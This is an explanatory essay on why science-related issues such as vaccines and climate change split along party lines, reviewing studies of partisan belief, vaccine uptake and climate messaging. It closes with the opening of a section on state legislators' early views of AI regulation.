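People who disagree can interpret new evidence the same way, wanting only to be right, and still disagree afterward. Suppose Ann is 80% sure that gun bans reduce crime and Bob is only 20% sure. Both read a study that finds more crime after a ban, and both judge that this result is four times as likely if bans don't reduce crime as if they do. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, divides each person's odds by four. Ann's odds fall from 4:1 to 1:1, or 50%, and Bob's fall from 1:4 to 1:16, or about 6%. Both have moved in the direction the evidence supports, but they are still 44 points apart.

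Different sources can also explain why the gap is wider among the well informed. Imagine that everyone starts undecided about a claim, and that each report from a source they trust doubles the odds they give to one side. Liberals' sources support the claim and conservatives' sources oppose it. People who seldom follow the news hear one report, which leaves the liberals 67% sure and the conservatives 33% sure. People who follow it closely hear three, and end up at 89% and 11%. The gap has grown from 33 points to 78, although all of them used the same rule. (If the three reports merely copied one another, the keen followers would be overconfident. That is an error, but not a motivated one.)

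This would explain Tesler's finding that conservatives who followed politics did not turn against climate science until the news began to present it as a partisan issue. But Kahan's theory also explains the finding, since before then nobody's identity depended on doubting climate science.

Prior beliefs could even have produced the result of Kahan's experiment. They shouldn't have mattered, because participants were asked only what the table showed. But people sensibly check a surprising result more carefully than an expected one, and numerate people are better at checking. Stagnaro and colleagues describe this alternative, in which people who score well on reasoning tests defer more to their existing factual beliefs, rather than to their political group. *Pro‐Science Beliefs* attributes a similar argument to the psychologist Gordon Pennycook.

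Yu and Opfer found some support for this when they reanalyzed their data. Numeracy helped people more when the correct answer agreed with their prior beliefs, for both guns and skin cream, even though no political party has a position on skin cream. However, the researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and their participants were right only about half the time, which is no better than guessing. Stagnaro and colleagues also tested the idea in their larger and better sample and found no sign that numerate people relied more on their prior beliefs.

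The same study gives the best evidence that prior beliefs don't fully explain the advantage of a politically welcome answer. When the researchers adjusted for what people had believed about the topic, that advantage fell only from 9.3 points to 8.1. Political identity seems to matter beyond a person's opinion of the particular facts. But it's difficult to measure prior beliefs fully in a short survey, so some of the remaining 8.1 points may reflect beliefs the questions missed.

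Kahan would add that people don't need different sources to disagree. He cites experiments in which people saw the same evidence about what scientists think, and credited or dismissed it depending on whether it fitted their group's position. These experiments are evidence against the idea that liberals and conservatives disagree only because they have heard different things. They don't rule out prior beliefs as an explanation, because someone confident of a fact has some reason to doubt an expert who denies it.

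Drummond and Fischhoff suggest two further explanations for the widening gap. One is that education raises people's confidence faster than their knowledge, which would push them toward more extreme answers. Earlier studies support this, because they found that the gap also widens with how much people think they know. Greater skill at defending a position can't explain that. The other is that educated people are more likely to know which side their party or church has taken. That would explain why education didn't divide people over nanotechnology, on which groups had hardly taken any position.

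All of these processes may operate at once, and none offers much hope that general science education will close an existing gap. The explanations differ on what might close it. Kahan thinks people will keep protecting their identity until a belief stops showing whose side they are on. If people are instead reasoning honestly from different sources, accurate information should persuade them when it comes from someone they already trust. A conservative who speaks up for climate science could help in either case, so their success wouldn't show which explanation was right.

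## Vaccines, from hepatitis B to the disputes of 2026

Hepatitis B and human papillomavirus (HPV) are sexually transmitted viruses that can cause cancer, and each has a vaccine. In the 1990s the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all children, and with little controversy states added it to the shots they require for school. When the CDC recommended the HPV vaccine for girls aged 11 and 12 in 2006, a national political fight followed. Dozens of state legislatures considered requiring it for school, and almost all of them refused. By 2013 only 33% of adolescent girls and 7% of boys had completed the HPV shots, while hepatitis B coverage had stayed at around 90% throughout the dispute.

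*A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines* (Kahan 2013) and *A Tale of Two Vaccines—and Their Science Communication Environments* (Kahan and Landrum 2017) both argue that the HPV fight was avoidable. They attribute it to the way the drug company Merck introduced its HPV vaccine, Gardasil. Merck asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for fast-track approval, which is reserved for treatments of serious diseases. Cervical cancer qualified, so the FDA at first approved the vaccine only for women and girls. A shot given only to girls against a sexually transmitted infection soon attracted headlines about promiscuity.

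Merck then paid for an effort to get state legislatures to require the vaccine. It worked through Women in Government, whose reputation for supporting sex education and opposing restrictions on abortion put off religious conservatives. Merck also agreed to contribute to the campaign of Rick Perry, the Republican governor of Texas, who ordered that the vaccine be required for school enrollment. Reporters found out about the contributions, the legislature overturned Perry's order before anyone had received a shot under it, and Merck stopped lobbying.

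New vaccines usually reach the school list with much less publicity. A state health board adds them after the CDC recommends them, and parents first hear about them from a pediatrician they chose. Groups on the religious right had promised not to oppose the HPV vaccine's approval if legislatures didn't require it. Kahan and Landrum think that under the normal process the FDA would have approved the vaccine for both sexes within three years, and it would probably have spread as uneventfully as the hepatitis B vaccine. Merck had a commercial reason to hurry because GlaxoSmithKline was about to release a rival vaccine.

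Kahan and other colleagues had tested part of this account in an experiment published in 2010. Participants read arguments about the HPV vaccine from fictional public health experts who seemed to hold different cultural values. Participants became more divided when an expert who seemed to share their values argued for the side they already leaned toward and an expert with opposing values argued for the other. When the experts swapped sides, the division disappeared. This is good evidence that signs of group conflict can change how people respond to medical advice, though it can't show what happened in real doctors' offices.

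| | Hepatitis B | HPV |
|---|---|---|
| Children the CDC first recommended it for | Boys and girls | Girls only |
| Who decided on school requirements | Mostly health boards | Mostly legislatures |
| Where parents probably first heard of it | Pediatrician | News coverage |
| How people catch the virus | Sex or infected blood | Almost entirely through sex |
| Time in use before the CDC recommended it for a whole age group | About a decade | Weeks |

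Kahan's account relies on the girls-only approval, the lobbying and the news coverage. But the two vaccines differed in other ways, and a comparison of two cases can't show which difference mattered. As *Global challenges of implementing human papillomavirus vaccines* notes, hepatitis B also spreads through blood, so a parent could accept that vaccine without thinking about a child's future sex life. *On the implications of desexualizing vaccines against sexually transmitted diseases* argues that the sexual side of HPV was harder to play down, and that by the 2000s people were more inclined to question vaccine advice. By its account, Merck had learned from hepatitis B and deliberately sold Gardasil as a vaccine against cancer. Many Americans also distrusted drug companies. *How Did We Get Here* cites a 2007 poll in which about 70% agreed that these companies put profits ahead of people.

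Low uptake isn't the same as polarization. The original HPV vaccine took three shots, at an age when healthy children seldom see a doctor, so many parents may not have got around to it. Kahan and Landrum hedge their account with words like "likely" and "arguably," but it is still plausible. It also fits the evolution cases in one respect, since both fights were largely about what public schools could require of other people's children.

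### Childhood vaccines before 2020

Americans had no comparable national fight over the rest of the childhood schedule. In 2013 Kahan wrote that critics of mandatory vaccination were few and that most of the public didn't share their hostility. Vaccination rates for polio, whooping cough, and measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) had been at least 90% for more than a decade, and fewer than 1% of children had received no vaccines. Some local clusters of refusal had outbreaks.

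Kahan objected to commentators who grouped vaccine refusal with doubts about evolution and climate change as examples of "distrust in science." Positions on evolution and climate already showed which side a person was on, and he worried that this grouping would make positions on vaccines show it too. An experiment by the Cultural Cognition Project gave his worry some support. People who read a message modeled on such commentary began to divide over vaccines along the same lines as over climate change and legalizing marijuana.

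Attitudes toward vaccines already differed somewhat by politics before the pandemic. *Antecedents of Vaccine Hesitancy in WEIRD and East Asian Contexts* describes two small studies that followed the 2016 election. In the first, Trump voters were more hesitant about vaccines than other voters, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for conservatism and belief in conspiracy theories. In the second, reading Donald Trump's old anti-vaccine tweets made his supporters more hesitant.

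Gallup's polls suggest that the larger change came later. In 2019 about half of Republicans and two-thirds of Democrats said it was extremely important for parents to vaccinate their children. By 2024 the Republican share had fallen to about a quarter, while the Democratic share was still above 60%. The gap between the parties more than doubled, almost entirely because the Republican share fell.

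### How COVID-19 divided the parties

Republicans and Democrats largely agreed when the pandemic began. *Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) reports that 89% of Democrats and 84% of Republicans approved of canceling large gatherings in March 2020. By the fall, only about half of Republicans still supported travel restrictions, and Democratic support was higher.

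The parties began to disagree about COVID-19 vaccines before any were available. *Why are some people reluctant to be vaccinated for COVID-19?* found that in May and June of 2020, about six months before the first shots, party affiliation was already strongly associated with whether people intended to get vaccinated. There were no safety data to react to yet, but people could already disagree about how dangerous the virus was, and Republican leaders often played down the danger.

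Prominent Democrats also gave their voters a reason for doubt that year, when Trump was promising a vaccine before the November election. In a debate on October 7, Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate for vice president, said she would take a vaccine that doctors recommended, but not one that only Trump told her to take. In *How political leaders could persuade more Americans to get a COVID-19 vaccination* (Anchorage Daily News, 2020), a political scientist reported on a survey of 4,998 adults, conducted in five rounds between April and December. People's intentions to get vaccinated were volatile and shifted as the leaders of the two parties disagreed.

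Republicans could have treated the vaccine as Trump's achievement, since his administration had paid to speed up its development. But Trump was vaccinated in private in January 2021 and did little to publicize his support for the vaccine after leaving office. That spring, Baxter-King and colleagues found that 79% of unvaccinated Democrats and 45% of unvaccinated Republicans said they were likely to get a shot. *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues* (Larsen, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) reports that 91% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans had been vaccinated by October 2021.

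The gap probably led to more deaths. By early fall, COVID-19 death rates in counties that had voted heavily for Trump were nearly three times as high as those in counties that had voted heavily for Joe Biden. These counties also differ in age, health and access to hospitals, so vaccination doesn't explain the whole difference. But the vaccines greatly reduced the risk of death, so a 29-point difference in uptake must explain some of it.

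Vaccine mandates made the argument more bitter, but they can't have started it. Biden announced a vaccinate-or-test rule for large employers in September 2021, months after the parties had split over vaccination, and the Supreme Court blocked it the following January. In the summer of 2021, Baxter-King and colleagues asked 10,298 unvaccinated people to imagine going to a restaurant, concert, sports game or trip, and randomly varied whether they would need proof of vaccination. The requirement made people slightly more willing to get vaccinated in most of these situations, and it did not consistently widen the gap between the parties. But missing an imagined concert is a much milder threat than losing a job. A real mandate also changes what the dispute is about, since someone who thinks a vaccine is safe can still object to being forced to take it.

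The parties divided over climate change much more slowly than over the pandemic. The party gap on whether warming had begun took eleven years to grow from 4 points to 34, while in the pandemic the parties went from near agreement to a 29-point gap in vaccination in about eighteen months. The near agreement was on a question about public gatherings, so it doesn't measure the same thing as the vaccination gap. One likely reason for the difference in speed is that almost everyone was following news of the pandemic, whereas climate messages had mostly reached people interested in politics. Another is that each adult had to decide whether to get vaccinated, and friends and relatives would often ask about it, whereas voters can go for years without telling anyone their views on climate change.

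### Federal policy and public opinion in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 Trump made Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, the secretary of health. In January 2026 the CDC shortened the list of vaccines it recommends for every child, removing hepatitis B but keeping HPV. The hepatitis B vaccine, Kahan's example of an uncontroversial vaccine, became controversial even though the disease still spreads in the same ways. This supports his view that controversy depends more on how leaders and institutions handle a vaccine than on the disease it prevents.

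By August 2026 Trump had also signed an executive order on childhood vaccines that called for splitting the combined MMR shot into three, given over several visits. *Midterm Election Update* (2026), from the health policy research organization KFF, reports that these changes have coincided with falling childhood vaccination rates, more exemptions from school requirements, and a major resurgence of measles. The country had more than 2,000 cases in 2025, the most in over thirty years. Federal policy can't be the only cause, because vaccination rates had been falling since the pandemic.

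Most Americans in both parties still support basic vaccines. *One Year In* (2026), a spring poll of 2,205 adults by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, found that 77% thought parents should have to vaccinate their children for school, including majorities across party lines. In October 2026, KFF found high confidence in many long-standing childhood vaccines among both Democrats and Republicans. About half of parents wrongly believed that spacing vaccines out is healthier, which suggests the idea behind Trump's order appeals well beyond one party.

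Brenan (2026), in *Perceived Importance of Childhood Vaccines Edges Up*, reports for Gallup that more than seven in ten Americans supported childhood vaccination in November, but that attitudes were less favorable than in past decades, especially among Republicans. YouGov reported in the same month that *30% of Republicans say American children get too many vaccines* (2026). Most parents do not want Kennedy's shorter vaccine schedule, according to KFF's *MAGA and MAHA Parents Are More Likely Than Others To Think* (2026), but it may appeal more to Trump's base.

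The pandemic had a less lasting effect on views of vaccine safety than these figures might suggest. In the Harvard and de Beaumont poll, 57% of Americans called childhood vaccines "very safe," down from 70% in 2022 but slightly above the 54% in 2019. These are national totals, so Democrats and Republicans could have moved in opposite directions.

Trust in the CDC has changed much faster than views of the vaccines. The share of Americans who trust its health recommendations fell from 77% in the spring of 2025 to 50% a year later, and the pollsters attribute the decline to "tremendous partisan division." Trust in state and local health agencies fell less, to 66% for state agencies and 70% for local ones. In a KFF (2026) poll taken in the weeks after the January cut, fewer than half of Americans were confident in federal agencies' ability to recommend vaccines for children. Parents have always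 relied on others to judge the evidence, so if Democrats and Republicans come to trust different agencies, they can end up following different vaccination schedules even if they agree that vaccines in general are worth having.

### What became of the "backfire effect"

Health officials have usually responded to false claims about vaccines by correcting them. *Effective Messages in Vaccine Promotion* (Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues, 2014) tested this approach and three others on a nationally representative sample of 1,759 American parents in 2011. The parents answered questions about their attitudes to vaccines, and about two weeks later the researchers randomly assigned them to five groups. One group read the CDC's evidence that the MMR vaccine doesn't cause autism. Another read about the dangers of measles, mumps and rubella, a third read a mother's account of her baby's hospitalization with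 measles, and a fourth saw pictures of sick children. The control group read about feeding birds.

None of the four messages made parents more willing to give the MMR vaccine to a future child. The autism correction reduced belief that vaccines cause autism. But among the third of parents with the least favorable attitudes to vaccines, it also lowered the predicted share who were "very likely" to vaccinate a future child to 45%, compared with 70% in the control group. Nyhan and colleagues suggest that these parents gave up one objection and brought others to mind. The frightening story about the baby made parents more likely to expect serious side effects from the vaccine, and the frightening pictures increased belief in the link with autism.

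The drop from 70% to 45%, which became a popular argument against correcting people, is weaker evidence than it looks. The study divided parents into five groups and three levels of attitude, so the drop compares roughly 120 parents who read the correction with roughly 120 who didn't. Parents answered about an imaginary future child, and the study did not track whether anyone was vaccinated. The parents also believed the correction, so the result doesn't show that facts strengthen false beliefs.

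That stronger claim, known as the backfire effect, came from a 2010 article by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler. They ran five experiments with students at a Catholic university, using mock news articles on subjects such as the Iraq war. In two of them, correcting a false claim strengthened belief in it among the people most inclined to believe it. Journalists and other researchers often treated this as a general law of psychology.

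Nyhan has since argued against that reading. In *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021), he reviews the later research and concludes that backfire effects are "extremely rare in practice." Other researchers ran a much larger series of experiments and found none. Corrections usually make people's beliefs somewhat more accurate, whatever their politics.

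False beliefs survive because the effect of a correction fades while people keep hearing the false claim from leaders they trust. When Barack Obama released his long-form birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans accepted that he was born in the United States, but by 2012 the share had fallen back to its earlier level. Corrections also tend to miss the people who need them. In the weeks before the 2016 election, only 3% of people who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check. Nyhan concludes that it would help more to discourage leaders from spreading false claims and to keep those claims from becoming attached to a party or group.

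### Whether the right politician can persuade people

If party leaders helped create the gap in COVID-19 vaccination, they might also be able to narrow it. In *Elite party cues increase vaccination intentions among Republicans* (2021), Sophia Pink and colleagues describe an experiment from March 2021 in which they showed 1,480 unvaccinated Republicans an endorsement of the vaccine from Republican leaders, one from Democratic leaders, or neutral material. Those who saw the Republican endorsement had vaccination intentions 7% higher than those who saw the Democratic one, and about 6% higher than those who saw the neutral material. The Democratic endorsement also made Republicans less willing to encourage others to get vaccinated.

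*Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters* (Robertson, Bentele and colleagues, 2021) found a similar benefit among 387 unvaccinated Trump voters. Those who saw a video of Trump recommending the vaccine were 85% more likely than a control group to say yes rather than no when asked if they intended to get it, though a relative figure like this sounds larger than the change in the share of people saying yes. Another trial from the same spring, *Can targeted messages reduce COVID-19 vaccination hesitancy?*, found only mixed evidence that Trump was an especially good messenger for conservatives. Its explanation is that people still unvaccinated by April 2021 were harder to persuade than those in studies from the summer of 2020, when the vaccine was still hypothetical.

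An endorsement that persuades one party can lower vaccination intentions overall when everybody hears it. In October 2020, Baxter-King and colleagues asked 14,946 people of all parties whether they would take a free, safe and effective vaccine, and randomly varied who had endorsed it. Adding Trump's name reduced the share who said they were likely to take it by 9 points overall. It helped a little among strong Republicans but put off many more Democrats. An endorsement from Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, raised the share by 5.5 points, with no clear difference between the parties. By the following April, Fauci's endorsement no longer raised the share, and endorsements from Biden and Obama each reduced it by about 10 points among people still unvaccinated.

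Plain information did better in the same project. In late 2022, Baxter-King and colleagues told some vaccinated adults that doctors expected a winter surge and that boosters were the best protection. This message raised their intention to get a booster by more than 8 points, about equally in both parties. Other factual messages had little or no effect, but none widened the gap between the parties. All of these experiments measured what people said they would do, and the participants came from an online survey marketplace.

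Larsen and colleagues measured actual vaccinations. In October 2021 they made a 27-second advertisement from news clips, mostly from Fox stations, in which Trump recommends the vaccine. They spent just under $100,000 showing it on YouTube in 1,014 counties, chosen at random from those where fewer than half of residents were vaccinated. It reached about 6 million people. In a survey the researchers ran before the trial, 40% of unvaccinated Republicans had a great deal of confidence in Trump's advice about the vaccine, compared with 23% for their own doctor's advice and 11% for the scientific community's. The figure for doctors is discouraging because Kahan had expected parents' trust in their pediatricians to protect new vaccines from politics.

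The researchers estimate that the advertisement led to 103 extra vaccinations in the average county, or about 104,000 in total, at a cost of roughly a dollar each. That would be much less than the $24 or so per extra vaccination spent in a Swedish trial that paid people to get vaccinated. But the estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 50 fewer vaccinations per county to about 260 more.

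The result looks stronger in the paper because Larsen and colleagues used a one-tailed test, which assumes that the advertisement could not have reduced vaccination. Even with this test, the probability of getting an effect this large by chance was just under 10%, and the usual threshold is 5%. They argue that the campaign could only help because it could only affect people who were still unvaccinated, most of whom were Republicans. This seems too confident, because endorsements from famous politicians reduced people's stated intentions in other experiments. The trial also didn't test an advertisement with a different speaker, so it can't show that Trump was the reason for any effect. A good advertisement with a local nurse might have worked as well.

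The advertisement seems to have worked better in counties where Trump had won less than about 69% of the vote in 2016 than in counties where he had won more, even though one might have expected him to have the most influence in the more supportive counties. Larsen and colleagues suggest that in the most conservative places, people who wanted the vaccine faced more pressure from neighbors not to get it. By the fall of 2021, crowds of Trump's supporters were booing when he recommended the shots.

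## What two decades of experiments on climate messages found

In most experiments on climate messages, researchers show people a text or a video and ask them questions a few minutes later. They have no outcome as concrete as the vaccinations that researchers could count when testing Trump's vaccine advertisement. Judged by people's answers, several kinds of message work, often in both parties. But the gains are usually a few percentage points, and the messages increase support for climate policy less than they change beliefs about what scientists think.

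### Telling people that scientists agree

A consensus message tells people what share of scientists agree on a finding. The usual one is that 97% of climate scientists have concluded that humans are causing climate change. Most Americans used to guess a much lower figure. *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2015) cites a 2014 survey in which only 12% put it at 90% or more.

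The "gateway belief" model predicts that people who learn the true share of climate scientists who agree that humans are causing climate change will become surer that it is happening and that humans are causing it, and will worry about it more. Those changes should then make them more willing to support public action.

The researchers tested the model by showing consensus messages to members of an online panel of 1,104 Americans and comparing them with a control group. The messages raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by 12.8 points, and Republicans responded more than Democrats, perhaps because Democrats' estimates had less room to rise. Multiplying the paper's coefficients along each path of the model shows how much that gain affects the later steps.

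| Step in the model | Implied gain on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| Estimated agreement among scientists | 12.8 |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 1.5 |
| Belief that humans are causing it | 1.9 |
| Worry | 1.3 |
| Support for public action | 0.5 |

Even these small later gains are uncertain. Druckman, Bayes and Bolsen (2019) point out in *A Research Agenda for Climate Change Communication and Public Opinion* that such studies randomly assign the message but not the beliefs that follow it. A participant in a receptive mood might have given higher answers to every question, and the model would then wrongly show one belief causing another.

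Kahan objected that advocates had publicized the consensus for two decades and the parties were still far apart. This shows that the message was not enough to close the gap, but as Druckman and colleagues note, nobody knows what opinion would have been without it. Van der Linden and colleagues answer that most Americans had never taken in the message.

A more serious worry was that consensus messages might strengthen skeptics' doubts. Ma, Dixon and Hmielowski tested this on 661 people and found that some Republicans and independents who already doubted human-caused warming felt manipulated by the 97% figure and became more doubtful. Van der Linden and two colleagues then reported no such resentment in a sample of 6,301. Druckman and colleagues, who review both studies, suspect that the effects of consensus messages depend on time and setting. They also note that most recent research finds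 no backfire. Nyhan reached the same conclusion about corrections in general.

The largest international test supports the first step of the gateway model and casts doubt on the last. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Geiger 2024) reports on 10,527 people, some of whom read the 97% message. Among those who did, estimates of scientific agreement rose by 0.47 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 68th. Belief that humans are causing climate change rose by 0.10, a move to the 54th percentile. Support for public action rose by 0.02, indistinguishable from zero. A second version, which added that 88% of climate experts consider climate change a crisis, worked no better.

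Two earlier meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, similarly found a substantial effect on perceived consensus (0.56) and small effects on people's own beliefs and worry (0.09 to 0.12). One of them covered several kinds of climate messages and found no effect on support for public action.

In the 27-country test, people on the right and people who distrusted climate scientists corrected their estimates of scientific agreement more than others, mainly because their first estimates were further off. This is good evidence that the message does not widen the political divide. But most participants came through social media, and 68% had a university degree. The 362 American participants already put scientific agreement at 88.5% on average, compared with 67% in the 2015 study, so we can't learn much from them about the Americans who know least about the consensus.

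The consensus message also did well in a recent American study. *How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides* (Reinhart and Pobis, 2026) describes how Stanford researchers tested the ten most-cited strategies for climate messages against one another. Several messages shifted attitudes among both Democrats and Republicans. The consensus message had the largest effect on belief that the world has warmed, but moved it by only a few percentage points. None of the ten made people more likely to say they would donate to an environmental group. Jan Voelkel, who led the study, compared such messages to physical therapy sessions, which have to be repeated.

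Researchers can still detect the effect on perceived consensus days or weeks later, according to Geiger, but opponents can also lower perceived consensus. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* describes experiments in which people lowered their estimates of scientific agreement after reading skeptical material, seeing falsely balanced news or watching a conspiracy video.

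All of this fits Kahan's finding that Republicans and Democrats mostly know that climate scientists are worried. People can learn how many scientists agree without being persuaded that the scientists are right.

### Appeals to conservative values

Environmental campaigns often focus on harm and injustice, which liberals tend to emphasize. Moral reframing means arguing for the same policy from values the audience cares about more, such as patriotism or purity. If conservatives object to climate action mainly because supporting it seems to mark a person as liberal, they should resist it less when a message presents it as conservative.

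*A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea along with many others by randomly assigning 31,324 Americans to one of 17 messages or exercises, or to a control group. The purity message warned that pollution was "tainting our lands" and asked people to write about whether America's natural world should be kept pure and sacred. Among Republicans, it raised a combined measure of financial support for climate causes by 7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2 to 11). Most of the other messages had little effect on Republicans.

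This result is more impressive than most because part of the measure was a real donation, and the purity message increased donations more than any other message did. But the purity message raised financial support by 6 points in the whole sample, nearly as much as among Republicans. If it worked by matching conservatives' values, it should have worked noticeably better on them. It may have worked because it was a well-written appeal to people's love of national parks.

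A patriotic message, which described protecting the environment as protecting the American way of life, was the most effective at getting people to write their representatives a letter, which the researchers delivered. In the control group, 41% wrote one. The patriotic message raised the odds by 27%, which means about 47% wrote one. The result was similar when the researchers counted only letters in favor of climate action. Only a quarter of the participants replied to a follow-up two weeks later, too few to tell whether any of the effects lasted.

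Reframing has failed elsewhere. Gligorić, Van Kleef and Rutjens tailored messages to American conservatives, but the messages didn't raise trust in scientists, according to *Preregistration*, the published plan for a new study of trust in climate scientists. One possible reason is that communicators guess wrong about what conservatives value. Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) argue in *Red, blue, and morally alike* that moral reframing works when it avoids incorrect assumptions. In an earlier tournament, some of the same researchers avoided guessing by asking people to choose their most important value and then showing them a message based on it.

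### Republicans and other unexpected messengers

A Republican who hears a fellow Republican accept climate science learns that a trusted person finds the evidence convincing and that someone can accept it and remain a Republican. The survey experiments about members of Congress described earlier suggest that such speakers could reduce doubt, but few real campaigns have tested the idea with a comparison group.

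In 2021, Matthew Goldberg and colleagues at Yale published an experiment in which a month-long campaign showed online videos to Republicans in two competitive congressional districts. The speakers included Bob Inglis, a former Republican congressman from South Carolina; Katharine Hayhoe, an evangelical climate scientist; and a retired Air Force general. In surveys of about 1,600 people, the campaign increased Republicans' belief that climate change is happening, human-caused and harmful by several percentage points.

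This trial is better evidence than a laboratory test because the videos had to compete for attention with everything else online. A shift of several points is also a good result for an advertising campaign. But the trial didn't show other Republicans the same arguments from a liberal speaker, so it can't separate the effect of the messengers from the effect of what they said. It also measured beliefs rather than votes, and two districts are weak evidence about the whole country.

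A joint appearance by both parties may be less persuasive than a Republican speaking to Republicans. Goldwert and colleagues tested a message describing how the Democrats Joe Biden and Kamala Harris had celebrated a bipartisan bill with the Republican senators Mitch McConnell and Rob Portman. It was not the most effective message for any outcome. Republican readers may have noticed the Democrats first.

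Messengers are also scarce. Inglis lost his seat in a Republican primary in 2010 after supporting a carbon tax, and other Republican politicians could conclude that they would risk their own seats by doing the same. Retired generals and evangelical scientists don't face primaries, but far fewer people have heard of them.

### Fear, and the 63-country comparison

People who use frightening climate messages hope that fear will make the danger feel urgent. Critics warn that it can make people feel helpless instead. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) found evidence for both views, depending on the outcome measured.

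Researchers tested 11 strategies on 59,440 people in 63 countries and measured four outcomes. The last was how much of a tedious online task, picking out certain numbers, people would do. For each page a participant completed, up to eight, the researchers paid to have a real tree planted.

| Outcome | Most effective strategy | Gain over the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Making it feel close in time and place | 2.3% |
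| Support for climate policy | Writing a letter to a child to read in the future | 2.6% |
| Willingness to share climate information | "Doom and gloom" messages | 12.1% |
| Trees planted | None | None |

Doom messages were by far the best way to get people to share climate information, even among people who mostly didn't believe in climate change. But among people with low to moderate belief, the same messages reduced support for climate policy. They also reduced tree planting. An organization that chose its messages by how often people shared them would therefore pick the kind most likely to put off the people it still needed to persuade.

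The strategies that reduced tree planting also took the longest, and people who had just spent several minutes on an exercise may have had less patience for a dull task. When the researchers adjusted for time, five strategies, including the consensus message, increased tree planting. This explanation is less convincing for the drop in policy support, since answering a few questions takes little effort.

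"Fear" may also be too broad a category. Gradidge (2026), in *Fear motivates and dread stalls*, distinguishes fear from dread and argues that they have opposite effects on support for climate action. In the American megastudy, a message that offered a solution along with the threat, as people often recommend, was less effective than one that combined success stories with the pleasure of taking part.

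That success-story message was one of the best overall, raising advocacy such as sharing videos and joining climate groups by 10 percentage points. It was also the best message for Democrats. Its main example was the Sunrise Movement, a progressive group of young climate activists. Republicans probably found this less inspiring, so the message may have widened the gap between the parties even though it worked well on average.

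The 63-country study also comes with a tool that lets anyone look up the best strategy for a particular group. In its results, for example, the consensus message raised policy support by 9% in Romania and lowered it by 5% in Canada. An appeal to purity increased tree planting by 40% among Australians under 40 and decreased it by 24% among wealthy Japanese. But with 11 strategies, four outcomes and hundreds of possible groups, many large differences will appear by chance. The researchers recommend checking any such result in a new trial before acting on it.

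### What a few points are worth

Defenders of these messages say that small effects are still useful because a sentence about the consensus costs almost nothing and can reach millions of people. That argument is reasonable if the aim is to win a close vote, but weaker if it is to end the division between the parties. A message that persuaded another 3% of Republicans and no Democrats would only narrow the party gap on whether warming has begun from 54 points to 51, even if its effect never faded.

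The outcomes these studies measure also make people look readier to act than they are. In the control group of the American megastudy, 65% committed to attending a climate march, although most Americans don't attend climate marches. Only 19% reported signing a petition when they had the chance. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues, 2025), another American tournament, tested 17 strategies on 7,624 adults. Its three main outcomes were what people intended to do, what they intended to share and how much good they thought various actions would do. The Stanford and 63-country results show that a message can change attitudes without changing what people are willing to give up.

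Participants in an experiment read one message, then go back to hearing from party leaders and commentators every day. Van der Linden and colleagues acknowledge that a controlled experiment may overstate a message's effect in ordinary life. Repetition might help, and Geiger cites evidence that a second consensus message still works on people who have heard contradictory claims since the first. But no campaign has repeated a message to the whole country as often as politicians repeat theirs.

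Some of the researchers doubt that better messages are the answer. Robb Willer, a leader of the Stanford project, told Reinhart and Pobis that the field should be willing to "dedicate our energies someplace else" if psychological techniques don't help. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that governments may have to act without waiting for individuals to change.

### Flooding in Southeast Florida

Local officials in Southeast Florida acted on climate change without first settling what residents believed about it. In 2010 Broward, Miami-Dade, Monroe and Palm Beach counties formed a compact to plan together. They agreed on a common projection of sea-level rise so that neighboring governments would build to the same assumptions, and in 2012 they published a joint plan covering matters such as drainage, water supply and roads.

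Much of this work addressed problems residents could see, such as flooded streets and salt water getting into wells. A homeowner could support bigger pumps without saying whether humans had caused the warming. The officials were open about climate change, since the compact had the term in its name and its plan also called for lower emissions. But they didn't require participants to agree about the cause.

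This fits Kahan's theory that people use scientific knowledge well when that doesn't require them to take a side. But a foundation paid for part of his research through a science communication project in the region, and he had a local collaborator on it, so he was not a neutral observer.

The compact is weaker evidence than a trial because nobody chose the four counties at random or set up a comparison group. The region was also an unusually easy place to get agreement. High tides flood some of its streets on sunny days, a lot of expensive property is at risk, and its three largest counties mostly voted Democratic in the compact's early years. Similar counties might have worked together on flooding regardless of the language their officials used.

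Later events in Florida suggest that this approach can win support for protection against the effects of warming more easily than for policies to limit it. In 2021 the Republican state government created a large program to pay for protection against flooding and rising seas. Three years later Governor Ron DeSantis signed a law that removed most mentions of climate change from state statutes. Florida's leaders also rejected policies to limit warming. Pumps and sea walls protect the people who pay for them, but most of the benefit of cutting emissions goes to people elsewhere, so it is harder to win support for cuts without agreement about what causes warming.

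## How AI risk entered party politics, 2019 to December 2026

State legislators in both parties mostly agreed about AI when they first had to deal with it, as Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff found in *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026). In December 2021 the three political scientists emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states replied. About 65% said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. When asked to choose between two statements, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern, while the rest said those risks would not be too difficult to address.

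Democratic and Republican legislators already disagreed about what to do about AI. In the survey, 67% of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans favored formal government regulation, and most Republicans preferred looser oversight. Democrats were also much more likely to think the risks of AI outweighed its benefits in policing (51% against 18%) and in autonomous weapons (65% against 29%), though the parties had been arguing about policing and defense long before AI. Only about 2% of legislators replied, so these figures are rough.

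### Four triggers

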